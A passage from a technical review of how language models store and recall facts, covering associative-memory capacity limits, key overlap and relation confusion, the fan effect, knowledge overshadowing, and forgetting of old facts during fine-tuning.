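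If all keys have length 1, the matrix returns the right answer with a weight of 1. It also adds the answer from every other fact, weighted by that fact's *key overlap* with the query. If the keys were all at right angles to each other, these extra answers would disappear, but a matrix with $d$ columns could then store at most $d$ facts.

The model scores each candidate answer by taking the dot product of this output with the candidate's vector. Even unrelated facts add noise to the score. Two random keys overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and so do two random answer vectors, so each unrelated fact contributes about $1/d$. These contributions have random signs and largely cancel, so $N$ of them add up to only about $\sqrt{N}/d$. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) derives the same figure for this type of memory.

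To look up a fact about a film, the key has to identify both the film and the relation. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, describe a one-layer transformer in which attention adds a vector for the subject to a vector for the relation, and the MLP uses the sum as its key. Suppose that the subject vector $s$ and the relation vector $r$ both have length 1 and are at right angles. The key is then

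$$k(s,r) = \frac{s + r}{\sqrt{2}},$$

and for two facts about the same subject, the overlap is

$$k(s,r)\cdot k(s,r') = \frac{s\cdot s + r\cdot r'}{2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2},$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two relation vectors. Even two completely unrelated relations overlap by half, because the keys share the subject.

Suppose that a memory with 1,000 dimensions holds the producer and the director of *Blade Runner* along with 10,000 unrelated facts. When the question is about the producer, Michael Deeley scores about 1 and the director, Ridley Scott, scores about $(1+\rho)/2$, so the margin between them is about $(1-\rho)/2$. The unrelated facts add noise of about $\sqrt{10{,}000}/1{,}000 = 0.1$ to each score, so the noise in the margin is about $0.1\sqrt{2}$, or 0.14. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the chance that Scott scores higher than Deeley depends on the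 similarity of the relations as follows.

| Similarity of the relations ($\rho$) | Key overlap | Margin | Chance of preferring Scott |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 36% |

The values of $\rho$ are illustrative, because nobody knows how similar "producer" and "director" are in the keys of a real model. But the example shows that confusion can arise even in a memory with plenty of spare capacity. An unrelated answer starts one point behind the right one. Across all 10,000 unrelated facts, with 10,000 possible wrong answers each, the chance of even one mistake is below one in 10,000.

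However, the example leaves out the producers of other films. Their keys share the relation, so they also overlap with the query by at least half. If the memory held 1,000 of them, they would add noise of about 0.5 to every score, which would swamp the margin. Each of those producers would also get an average score of about 0.5, so the memory would sometimes return the producer of the wrong film. A language model that stored its facts by simple addition would recall very little, so real models must do something better.

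### What training can correct

Training doesn't have to add up the facts in this way. It can adjust the matrix to cancel overlaps between the keys it has seen. For two keys $k_1$ and $k_2$ with overlap $c$, the correction is to store the first answer with

$$\tilde{k}_1 = \frac{k_1 - c\,k_2}{1-c^2}$$

in place of $k_1$. This vector has a dot product of exactly 1 with $k_1$ and exactly 0 with $k_2$. With the same correction for the second fact, a question about the producer no longer brings back any trace of the director. The method extends to any set of keys in which no key is a combination of the others.

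Unfortunately, keys made by adding subjects and relations *are* combinations of each other. Suppose that a person X was born in Paris and studied in Warsaw, the reverse of Marie Curie. Then

$$k(\text{Curie},\text{born}) + k(\text{X},\text{studied}) = k(\text{Curie},\text{studied}) + k(\text{X},\text{born}),$$

because both sides contain the same four vectors. Any matrix must therefore give the same total output for both sides. But the correct answers on the left are both Warsaw, so the left side should favour Warsaw over Paris, and those on the right are both Paris, so the right side should favour Paris over Warsaw. No matrix can do both, however well it has been trained. This is the same difficulty that the additive account of attention heads ran into with Curie. The transformers that Nichani and colleagues analyse avoid it because each relation has its own set of answers, so one city could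 never answer both questions.

An MLP can solve the problem because its neurons are nonlinear. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) constructs one that recalls every stored fact from the sum of a subject vector and a relation vector. It has a neuron for each pair of subject and answer, and under each relation every answer belongs to exactly one subject. When the question is where Curie was born, the neuron for Curie and Warsaw matches both her name and "born", so it gets an input of 2. Two neurons for Paris each get an input of 1. The neuron for Curie and Paris matches only her name, and the neuron for X and Paris, where X is the subject born in Paris, matches only "born". Adding the inputs would tie Warsaw and Paris at 2, but the neurons square their inputs, so Warsaw scores 4 and Paris scores 1 + 1 = 2.

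That design needs many neurons, because their number grows with the number of subjects multiplied by the number of answers. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an MLP that needs fewer, in which each neuron multiplies two random readings of the key. This MLP approximates a memory that squares every key overlap. In the *Blade Runner* example with $\rho = 0.6$, squaring reduces the overlap from 0.8 to 0.64, so the margin rises from 0.2 to 0.36. With $m$ neurons, the noise per answer is about $\sqrt{N/(md)}$, or 0.05 for 4,000 neurons. The chance of preferring Scott drops from 8 per cent to far below 0.1 per cent, although this MLP has 12 times as many weights as the matrix.

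Garcia and colleagues also point out a problem that correcting the matrix does not solve. Attention layers give the MLP only an approximate key. They tested this by inserting MLPs with stored facts into a small transformer that had to pick out one key among irrelevant tokens. An MLP could recall every fact from the exact keys once its smallest margin was above zero, but the whole transformer became accurate only when the margins were clearly larger. The error in the key also grew as they added irrelevant tokens.

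Keys that are close together leave less room for errors in the key. Two keys with overlap $c$ are a distance of $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ apart, which is 1 for an overlap of 0.5 but only 0.63 for an overlap of 0.8. The correction described above restores the margin to 1, but it amplifies errors in the key by the same factor. With or without the correction, a memory holding just these two facts gives the wrong answer once the error moves the key past the midpoint between the two stored keys. A model that has learned both facts perfectly could therefore still confuse them when a long or awkward prompt produces an imprecise key, unless earlier layers have moved the keys apart.

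### How many facts fit?

*Storage capacity* is the number of facts that a memory can hold before it starts to make mistakes. Nichani and colleagues proved that it grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. In their experiments, they trained memories on more and more associations and recorded the largest number that each could recall with at least 99 per cent accuracy. For a linear memory, that number $N$ followed

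$$N \log N \propto d^2,$$

and for an MLP with $m$ neurons it followed

$$N \log N \propto md.$$

Both $d^2$ and $md$ are proportional to the number of weights. The number of facts stored in one-layer transformers also grew in proportion to the total number of weights, and attention weights could partly replace MLP weights.

Barnfield and colleagues have since found the exact limit for linear memories with random vectors. As the memory becomes very large, the best possible matrix can recall all $N$ facts if $d^2$ is more than $2N\ln N$, and no matrix can if it is less. Simply adding the facts together requires $d^2$ to be more than $8N\ln N$. For 1,000 dimensions, the limits are about 46,500 facts for the best matrix and 13,000 for simple addition. The logarithm appears because the right answer has to score higher than every other answer, and the highest of many noisy scores rises slowly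 as more are added.

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, explain how a trained matrix does so much better than one made by simply adding the facts together. With simple addition, the scores of the right answers vary widely, and some fall below the score of a wrong answer. The best matrix instead raises every right answer to just above the score that the highest-scoring wrong answer is likely to reach. An efficient memory that is nearly full therefore has small margins for almost every fact, which would make it sensitive to imprecise keys. They also found that memories of practical size held more than the formula predicts, because the formula becomes accurate only slowly as size increases.

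These limits assume that the keys are independent of each other. Giorlandino and colleagues note that capacity stays the same if all the vectors vary more in some directions than in others, provided they still vary in every direction, because the matrix can undo the stretching. But two facts about *Blade Runner* have related keys in a different sense, since they share a subject. For keys and answers in any arrangement, Garcia and colleagues show that their MLP stores $N$ facts with a number of weights proportional to

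$$N \log N \left(\frac{P_{\text{key}}\,P_{\text{val}}\,P_{\text{align}}}{S}\right)^{2}.$$

Here $P_{\text{key}}$ measures how much more the keys overlap than random ones would, $P_{\text{val}}$ does the same for the answers, and $S$ is the strength of the right answer's signal. $P_{\text{align}}$ is high when facts with overlapping keys also have answers that are hard to tell apart. Doubling any of the three penalties quadruples the number of weights needed. All three could plausibly be high for facts about a film's director and producer, since the relations are similar and both answers are names of people in the film industry.

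The formula describes one way of building an MLP, and ordinary training uses weights more efficiently. In tests with random vectors, trained MLPs needed only about a sixth to a tenth as many weights as the best version that Garcia and colleagues constructed.

### Does measured overlap predict errors?

In *Adversarial Concept Search* (June 2026), Lu, Zhang and colleagues tested whether overlapping internal vectors predict a model's mistakes on tasks that combine two things it already knows. For example, to give the birth year of the author of *1984*, the model needs to know that George Orwell wrote the book and what year he was born. Lu and colleagues recorded the model's internal vector for each of the simpler questions and calculated an interference score, which for two vectors is half the absolute value of their cosine similarity. They could make a prediction without running the combined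 question.

Llama 3.2 3B did worse on combined questions with higher interference scores. When Lu and colleagues grouped the questions by score, the correlation between a group's score and its accuracy was −0.855. Correlations across group averages are usually much stronger than those across individual questions, so this figure overstates how well the score predicts any single mistake. But the score still predicted individual mistakes better than chance, and OLMo 7B and Qwen2.5 14B showed similar patterns.

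The other task was recalling facts in different languages. To predict whether a model would complete "la capital de España es" correctly, Lu and colleagues compared the model's vector for the English version of the prompt with a set of directions that were prominent in Spanish text in general. Accuracy was lower when the overlap was greater. The overlap score beat the baseline for every language in Llama 3.2 3B, Llama-2 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, except for Chinese in Qwen. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen may recall facts directly in Chinese because much of its training text was Chinese.

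In both tasks, they first subtracted the average vector for each type of prompt, because otherwise the type of prompt largely determined the similarities. *Information Anxiety* compared relations without correcting for wording in this way.

These results support the general idea that overlap causes mistakes, but they don't test the *Blade Runner* case. Lu and colleagues compared two steps of one question, or a fact with a language. They did not compare two facts about one subject and check whether the model answered with the wrong one. The evidence from the language models is also correlational, so some other property of a question, such as how rare the fact is, could affect both overlap and accuracy.

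In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) tested competition between similar items more directly, but in a search system that stored sentences as vectors and retrieved the one closest to a query. Retrieval got worse with age when they added 10,000 competitors, but barely did without them. Competitors from the same article appeared to interfere more than those from other articles, although the difference was small and the margins of error overlapped.

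The number of dimensions mattered much more. Interference was substantial when vectors were reduced to 64 dimensions and almost disappeared with 256 or more. But Barman and colleagues found that three common models for turning sentences into vectors, which have 384 to 1,024 dimensions, effectively used only about 16 of them. Two random directions in 16 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.25, about eight times as large as in 1,000 dimensions. In one of these models, retrieval failed completely once each sentence had 20 competitors from the same article.

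The search system compared vectors as they were, but a trained weight matrix can rescale the directions that vary little, as Giorlandino and colleagues showed. The search result therefore doesn't show that language models store their facts in 16 dimensions. How well rescaling works in practice depends on how much noise those directions contain. In Llama-2, the number of neurons that two relations shared also poorly predicted whether removing one relation's neurons would harm the other.

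### Too little capacity or too much overlap?

Interference could be common because the model stores too many facts for its size, or because the keys for certain facts are too close together. In their simplest forms, these two explanations predict different errors.

| | Too little capacity | Keys too close together |
|---|---|---|
| Facts most at risk | Those that appear rarely in training | Those with a close neighbour, even if they are common |
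| Typical wrong answer | Varied, or a common answer of the right type | The neighbour's answer |
| Effect of a larger model | Fewer errors of every kind | Fewer errors only if the model also separates the keys |
| Effect of popularity | Helps, because the fact has a stronger signal | Could do harm, because the subject has more neighbours |

Most of the evidence on overall accuracy fits the capacity explanation. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten academic references on each of 24 topics and checked the results against databases of publications. The topics ranged from some with millions of publications to some with fewer than 50. For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

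$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma),$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of publications on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. These two quantities explained 60 per cent of the variation in quality, and 74 to 94 per cent within a single family of models. Smith and colleagues interpret this as a signal that gets stronger when a topic is more common, against a level of noise that falls as the model grows. The toy models in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* behaved similarly, in that they tended to represent frequent features better.

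Recall was better for topics with more publications, even though those topics also have more references that a model could mix up. Any harm from crowding was therefore smaller here than the benefit of frequency. The models weren't told which references to list, however, and probably listed the best-known ones. Smith and colleagues also didn't record whether a wrong detail, such as an author or a year, came from another paper on the same topic.

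A model that has only partly learned a fact can give common answers of the right type. Nichani and colleagues proved that, in a simplified transformer, training first passes through a stage in which the model uses the relation but not the subject. Asked for the capital of France at this stage, it names the capital of a random country. A model that has rarely seen a subject might still be at this stage for that subject, which would explain why errors about obscure people often look like guesses.

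But a shortage of capacity can also cause relation confusion. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* trained small transformers on 4,096 subjects with 16 relations each, using vectors with too few dimensions to hold all the facts. Every relation drew on the same pool of answers, as birthplaces and places of study do. In between 78 and 84 per cent of errors, the model gave the subject's answer for a different relation, compared with 0.37 per cent expected by chance. When the largest of these models, with 48 dimensions, made an error, it typically ranked the right answer third out of 4,096.

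These models store all of a subject's answers in its vector, so if the vector has too few dimensions, the answers overlap and the MLP receives a mixture of them. In other models, the subject vectors were random and fixed, so the attention and MLP weights had to store the facts. At about the same accuracy, relation confusion made up 39 per cent of those models' errors, compared with 84 per cent when the subject vectors were trained.

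A high rate of relation confusion therefore wouldn't be enough to show that similar relations have overlapping keys. Stronger evidence would be a model often confusing director with producer but rarely with other relations that also have people as answers, and the difference persisting in larger models. The small transformers can't provide this evidence, because their facts were random and no two relations were more alike than any others. They also can't show whether interference is worse for popular subjects, because every subject had the same number of facts.

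## Does knowing more about an entity make each fact harder to recall?

Knowing more about an entity doesn't generally seem to make a language model worse at recalling each fact. Confusion more likely arises when training text mentions one fact about the entity much more often than another, and the model gives the common answer in place of the rare one. However, the clearest results on how the number of facts affects recall come from facts listed in a prompt. For facts stored in a model's weights, no experiment has fully separated the effect of how many facts there are from the effect of how often each is mentioned.

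Popularity could affect recall in two opposite ways. Facts about a popular entity tend to appear more often in the training text, which helps the model learn each one. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), a model recalled frequent facts more reliably within individual languages, and in Russian it was almost always right about facts that appeared more than 1,000 times. But popular entities also have more facts, and therefore more competing answers. *Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (2023) notes that popular entities usually have many more entries in Wikidata. In that study, the number of facts extracted from a language model about each person correlated at 0.61 with the number in Wikidata.

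### The fan effect in people

Psychologists call the number of facts linked to a concept its *fan*. In 1974, John Anderson had participants learn sentences that each put a person in a place, such as "The doctor is in the park", and then asked whether particular pairs of person and place had been among them. Participants showed a *fan effect*, taking longer to answer when the person or the place had appeared in more of the sentences, whether the right answer was yes or no.

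ACT-R, a computational theory of human thought that Anderson helped develop, explains the effect through the *activation* of each memory. The higher a memory's activation, the faster and more reliably a person retrieves it. It depends on practice and on the cues in the question:

$$\text{activation} = B + \sum_{c} w_c\,(s - \ln f_c).$$

Here $B$ reflects how well practised the memory is, $w_c$ is the attention given to cue $c$, and $f_c$ is that cue's fan. The part in brackets is the strength of the association between the cue and the memory, which equals a maximum, $s$, minus the natural logarithm of the fan. Doubling the fan therefore lowers the strength by 0.69, whether from one fact to two or from ten to 20.

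The formula includes both effects of popularity, because $B$ grows roughly with the logarithm of how often someone has used the memory. Suppose a question has two cues, a film and a relation, each with a weight of 0.5. If one film has ten times as many facts as another, each of its facts loses $0.5 \times \ln 10$, or 1.15. If the person has also practised each of those facts ten times as often, each fact also gains $\ln 10$, or 2.30, so the better-known film's facts are easier to recall. They would be harder to recall only if practice per fact grew more slowly than the square root of the number of facts.

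The fan effect also depends on how the facts fit together. In a 1991 study, Radvansky and Zacks found the effect when one object was in several places, but not when several people were in one place. One explanation is that people can combine several facts about one place into a single mental model, but need several models for an object in several places.

### Facts listed in a prompt

Roberts, Moore and colleagues tested six open models for the fan effect in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect* (2024). Their prompts listed half the members of a category, such as birds, and asked whether a particular bird was in the list. They used how typical people consider each bird as a stand-in for fan, because typical birds share features with many others. When the bird was not in the list, Mistral and SOLAR were less confident that it was absent if it was typical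 than if it was unusual. RoBERTa, GPT-2, Llama-2 and Llama-3 showed no significant effect. When the bird was in the list, Mistral and SOLAR showed no human-like fan effect either.

Roberts and colleagues then gave Mistral and SOLAR 26 sentences based on Anderson's design. For pairs that weren't in the list, both models became less confident of the right answer as the person's fan rose. SOLAR's confidence, however, rose with the place's fan. For pairs in the list, fan had no significant effect. The researchers caution that the differences in probability may be too small to cause mistakes.

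The 2026 version of *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) reports a larger effect in GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in 2025. The prompt listed 980 pairs of made-up objects and locations, with fans from 1 to 20. The model then judged those pairs and 980 false ones that recombined the same words. Cao and colleagues ran the experiment five times with new words and compared the results with two older studies of people. In the table, a hit is a true pair that the model or person accepted, and a false alarm is a false pair they accepted.

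| Test | Change in fan | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Wickelgren and Corbett, 1977) | 1 to 2 | 98% to 90% | 3% to 7% |
| People (Reder and Ross, 1983) | 1 to 4 | No consistent decline | 9% to 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 to 20 | 97% to 99% | 17% to 53% |

GPT-4.1 did not lose the true pairs as fan rose, but it accepted three times as many false ones. The researchers also measured the model's evidence for each pair $q$ as

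$$a(q) = \log\frac{P(\text{old}\mid q)}{P(\text{new}\mid q)},$$

where "old" means that the pair was in the list. For true pairs, the average rose from about 6.6 to 8.3. For false pairs, it rose from about −4.7 to 0, the point at which the model is undecided.

This result does not fit ACT-R well, because ACT-R predicts that the evidence for true pairs should weaken. It fits better with *global matching* theories of memory, in which a pair seems familiar if it resembles many studied items. In these theories, a false pair becomes more convincing as its two words appear in more true pairs, even if they never appear together. The model's overall ability to tell true from false pairs was lower at a fan of 20 than at its peak, but it did not fall steadily. *The Interference Gap* (2026), like ACT-R, assumes that this ability declines steadily with the logarithm of fan.

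In this experiment, an object with a fan of 20 also appears in the list more often than one with a fan of 1, so the cause could be repetition of the word instead of the number of different partners. The description of the highest level must also be incomplete or wrong. Its 20 objects and 20 locations make only 400 possible pairs, and the list contained 400 pairs at that level, which leaves no new combinations to use as false pairs. However, false alarms began to rise at a fan of 3, so the trend does not depend on the highest level alone.

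The false alarms are also not relation confusion, because the list had only one relation, location. A false pair gives an object a location that belongs to other objects. This is more like answering "Who produced this film?" with another film's producer than with the same film's director.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested competing answers more directly by requiring models to produce an answer. They gave 39 models prompts that repeatedly changed the value of each of 46 categories, for example from "visual art: impressionism" to "visual art: baroque", then asked for either the first or the latest value in each category. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94 per cent for both questions. With 300 values, it was 25 per cent for the first value and 3 per cent for the latest.

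In at least 97 per cent of errors, the model gave either no value or another value from the same category. Fewer than 1 per cent of wrong answers were values that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Competing answers can therefore make up most of a model's mistakes without causing many, since accuracy on the first value was still 96 per cent with 50 values per category. The longest prompts contained 13,800 pairs, so their length could explain part of the later decline. Larger models were better at giving the first value, but size did not significantly predict accuracy on the latest value. The values in a category all had the same relation to it and differed only in their order, so these errors were not relation confusion.

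Text in a prompt can interfere with recall even without suggesting a competing answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report that putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the logit for "Berlin" by 1.1. Putting "The capital of France is Paris" there instead raised it by 1.8, presumably by showing what kind of answer to give. In tests on open models, irrelevant text had almost no effect on the information retrieved about the subject. Restoring the outputs of attention heads in the middle layers recovered 41 to 90 per cent of the loss in the right answer's logit.

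Prompt experiments are therefore a poor guide to how many facts the weights can hold. Each fact in a prompt has its own tokens, which attention heads can read directly, and the hard part is finding the right ones. Facts stored in the weights have to share the same parameters. The prompt experiments show that models can mistake familiar words for a fact they have seen and can give a competing answer instead of the correct one, but not that either error happens because a model has learned many facts about a famous person or film.

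### Facts trained into the weights

Few experiments have varied the number of facts per subject in a model's weights. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* did so in small transformers that learned 4,096 subjects with between 2 and 16 facts each. The study found that the number of dimensions needed to learn everything grew in proportion to

$$R \log N,$$

where $R$ is the number of facts per subject and $N$ is the number of subjects. Doubling the facts per subject therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed, whereas doubling the subjects from 4,096 to 8,192 adds only about a twelfth. But the extra facts did no harm when the model had enough room. With 128 dimensions or more, the models recalled every fact at every value of $R$.

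One study of a full-sized model appears to show crowding. In *The Price of Meaning*, Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) counted how many Wikipedia passages closely resembled each PopQA question. Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered all the questions with fewer than 50 such passages, but only 26 per cent of those with 50 to 200 and 11 per cent of those with more than 1,000. The researchers attribute the decline to interference in the weights.

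The comparison did not control for how often each fact appeared in training or for the relation in the question. Some relations may be harder and also have more similar passages. The passages could also be about other subjects, so their number does not measure fan. It is not a simple measure of popularity either, because accuracy on PopQA generally rises with popularity. A 7-billion-parameter model's perfect score on the group with the fewest similar passages suggests that this group was unusually easy or very small.

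Other comparisons do not show harm from having more facts about an entity. *Beyond Questions* groups entities by popularity, which roughly tracks the number of facts about each one. Precision was no lower for the group with the most facts than for the group with the fewest, and DeepSeek V3.2 recalled a larger share of the facts about the group with the most (36 per cent compared with 26 per cent). However, because these entities are also more popular, extra training on each fact could hide some harm from having more facts.

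*Popular but Wrong* partly addressed this problem by using partial correlations, and found no loss of accuracy for more popular subjects. A strong crowding effect should have lowered accuracy, because the model would have had more facts about a popular subject to confuse with the right one.

### When a common fact hides a rare one

Imbalance between facts can cause a different problem, called *knowledge overshadowing*, in which a model answers a rare question as if it were a similar but more common one. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The answer fits the country but not the relation, so this case looks like relation confusion.

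To see how they measure the effect, suppose that a model's training text contains 50 statements that Ridley Scott directed *Blade Runner* and five that Michael Deeley produced it. The *frequency ratio* is the number of common statements, $m$, divided by the number of rare ones, $n$:

$$P = \frac{m}{n} = \frac{50}{5} = 10.$$

The *length ratio* compares the length of the whole question with the length of the part that makes it different. If the prompt is "The producer of Blade Runner is" and each word is one token, only "producer" distinguishes it from the question about the director. The other five tokens are shared, so

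$$L = \frac{5+1}{1} = 6.$$

The *relative hallucination rate* is

$$R = \frac{\text{HR}}{\text{RR}},$$

where RR is the probability that the model answers "Ridley Scott" when asked for the director, and HR is the probability that it gives the same answer when asked for the producer. If RR is 0.9 and HR is 0.36, then $R$ is 0.4. Dividing by RR takes account of how well the model has learned the common fact, since a model that has never learned about Scott cannot give his name by mistake.

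Zhang and colleagues trained models on sentences made of random tokens, with frequency ratios from 2 to 100. They found that $R$ rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each of three quantities:

$$R(P)=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c}, \qquad R(L)=\beta\log\frac{L}{L_c}, \qquad R(S)=\gamma\log\frac{S}{S_c}.$$

$S$ is the size of the model, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. The paper calls this formula the *log-linear law*. Suppose that $R$ rises by 0.1 whenever $P$ doubles. With 100 statements about the director instead of 50, $R$ would rise from 0.4 to 0.5. But if the text contained 500 statements about the director and 50 about the producer, $P$ would still be 10, so the formula would predict the same $R$ even though the film would be ten times as popular.

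The researchers then fine-tuned models with between 160 million and 13 billion parameters on artificial facts. The law predicted the relative hallucination rates with an average error of 8 per cent of the measured value. However, many of these facts don't test relation confusion. In one example, the answer is "Dubai" for five different events and "Istanbul" for a sixth. A model that answers "Dubai" every time is giving the most frequent answer of the right type, not confusing two facts about one event.

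The experiments also did not separate imbalance from total frequency. Every set of artificial facts had one rare statement and between 2 and 100 common ones, so a higher ratio also meant more statements in total. Nobody appears to have tested the prediction that multiplying both counts by ten would make no difference.

### Do larger models overshadow more?

The rise in $R$ with model size is surprising because larger models generally recall more facts, as Smith and colleagues found for academic references. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress information more efficiently and so extend common patterns to rare cases more readily. They also derive an upper bound on the model's errors about the common facts, which falls as those facts become more frequent. But learning common facts better does not by itself imply making more mistakes about rare ones.

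Differences in training may have contributed to the result about model size. In the fine-tuning experiments, models with up to 2.8 billion parameters learned from 16 examples at a time, while larger ones learned from one at a time, so the larger models' weights were updated about 16 times as often. This difference cannot explain variation among the smaller models, but it makes the comparison across the full range less reliable. Fine-tuning on a few thousand artificial statements may also differ from training on billions of sentences about real subjects.

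Evidence from ordinary training is limited to examples. Zhang and colleagues asked OLMo 7B for lists of people who met two conditions and compared its answers with its public training data. Its list of outstanding male nurses included a woman and someone connected with soccer. The common combination appeared 112,177 times and the rare one 5,124 times, so a combination can be overshadowed even when it appears thousands of times. These examples concern groups of people and do not give an error rate. A follow-up, *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025), traces overshadowing through attention heads and over the course of training.

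### Reducing the influence of the common fact

Zhang and colleagues also developed a remedy called CoDA, which changes how a system chooses words from the model's probabilities and requires no further training. It hides one word of the question at a time to find the word that the model is neglecting. It then compares each candidate answer's probability with and without that word. For most candidates, the new score is

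$$\log p(y\mid X)-\log p(y\mid X'),$$

where $y$ is the candidate answer, $X$ is the full question and $X'$ is the question with the word hidden.

Suppose a model asked for the producer of *Blade Runner* gives Scott a probability of 0.5 and Deeley 0.3. With "producer" hidden, it gives them 0.7 and 0.05. Scott's score is $\ln(0.5/0.7)$, or −0.34, and Deeley's is $\ln(0.3/0.05)$, or 1.79. CoDA would choose Deeley because the word "producer" made him more likely. It chooses only among answers with at least 1 per cent of the top candidate's probability, which prevents it from picking a very unlikely name just because that name's probability has risen.

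In tests with the chat version of Llama-2 7B, CoDA raised accuracy from 41 to 65 per cent on questions about when events happened, and from 21 to 47 per cent on the random-token facts. Another decoding method, DoLa, reached 54 and 32 per cent respectively. These gains suggest that the models often had some information about the rare answer but gave it too little weight. CoDA worked less well when the common fact was more dominant, and the tests did not cover different relations of real, well-known subjects.

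### Total popularity or imbalance?

The associative memory that adds up its stored facts shows why total popularity and imbalance can have different effects. Suppose it stores each fact with a strength equal to the number of times the fact is mentioned, and the keys for director and producer overlap by 0.8. When asked about the producer, it scores Deeley at the number of producer mentions and Scott at 0.8 times the number of director mentions. The table leaves out all other facts.

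| Director mentions | Producer mentions | Deeley's score | Scott's score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 | Deeley |
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 400 | Deeley |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 40 | Scott |
| 500 | 50 | 50 | 400 | Scott |

Making the film ten times as popular does not change the answer. The answer changes to Scott when the director is mentioned more than $1/0.8$, or 1.25, times as often as the producer, so a tenfold difference is more than enough. Adding more facts also does little harm if they are all mentioned equally often. If the composer and each screenwriter also had 50 mentions and the same key overlap, each would score 40, still below Deeley's 50. Extra facts would matter mainly by giving random noise more chances to push a wrong answer ahead. In ACT-R, by contrast, every additional fact weakens the film's association with all the others.

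Real models can learn to correct for overlap, so they won't behave exactly like this simple memory. But most of the evidence fits it better than the idea that knowing more about an entity generally makes each fact harder to recall. Models usually recall facts better for entities with higher total popularity. Imbalance increased errors in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, although the experiments did not fully isolate its effect.

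In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models tested on pairs of scientists made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which also counts against the idea that fame alone attracts wrong answers. The error rate was 8 per cent in those cases and 14 per cent in the others for one GPT setting, and 17 and 34 per cent for one Claude setting. Fame still seems to matter in some tests, such as the multiple-choice questions in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*. However, both studies compared different entities, not different facts about one entity.

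Imbalance in how often an entity's facts are mentioned is therefore the better-supported explanation for relation confusion, but the support is indirect. Popular entities could be more prone to confusion if their facts are covered less evenly. For example, text about Barack Obama may mention Chicago much more often than Honolulu, while the few documents about an obscure politician may mention a birthplace and a workplace equally often. A study that sorted questions only by page views would find more confusion for popular people, even if the imbalance was the cause.

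## Does learning new facts damage similar old ones?

Learning new facts can make a language model forget old ones, especially when the new and old subjects have similar names. Directly editing a model's weights to change one fact about a subject can also disrupt its other facts about that subject, and the model sometimes gives the new answer to unrelated questions. These editing effects are the closest experimental parallel to relation confusion, but they may not reflect what happens in ordinary training.

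Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported in 1989 that a small neural network trained on sums that involved adding one, then on sums that involved adding two, soon stopped answering the first set correctly. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. The new examples change the same weights that held the old answers, and the new training doesn't reward the network for preserving them.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

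In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues found a milder version of this in language models. As a model learned new facts during fine-tuning, it began to miss questions it had previously answered correctly. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the finding and looked for its cause.

Their main model was Qwen2.5 1.5B. They tested it 20 times on each question, with different solved examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model was right every time and as unknown if it was never right, and left out everything in between. They then made three sets:

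- **Known facts for training.** These 8,000 facts taught the model the question format.
- **Unknown facts for training.** These 8,000 facts gave it something new to learn.
- **Held-out known facts.** The model did not see these during fine-tuning, so errors on them measured forgetting.

The facts covered four relations: a place's country, a country's capital, and an artwork's language and country of origin.

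After one or two passes through the training data, the model had learned the format and answered 93 per cent of the held-out questions correctly. As it memorised the unknown facts, its accuracy fell about 15 points, to 78 per cent. Without the unknown facts in the training data, its accuracy stayed at about 96 per cent. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B scored 11 to 12 points lower when the training data included unknown facts than when it contained only known ones.

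Accuracy fell more on facts that were less securely learned. The 1.5B model's accuracy fell by about 21 points on facts it had originally got right with only some of the prompts, compared with 13 points on known facts over the same period.

Kaplan and colleagues also tried training only some of the weights.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Held-out facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
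| MLPs only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention weights protected the old facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones. Training parts of the MLPs gave results in between. With only the gate and up-projection matrices trained, for example, the model learned 24 per cent of the new facts and got 88 per cent of the held-out facts right. The amount of forgetting therefore seems to depend on how much the model learns. One appendix says that training all the attention weights does not prevent forgetting, but the study's figures contradict this.

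### Habit, capacity or overlap?

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. Fine-tuning on unknown facts might teach a model to answer even when it doesn't know the answer, in which case any unknown facts should do similar harm. The model might be running out of capacity, in which case the harm should grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about. Or the new facts might interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations, in which case the harm should depend on how similar the representations are.

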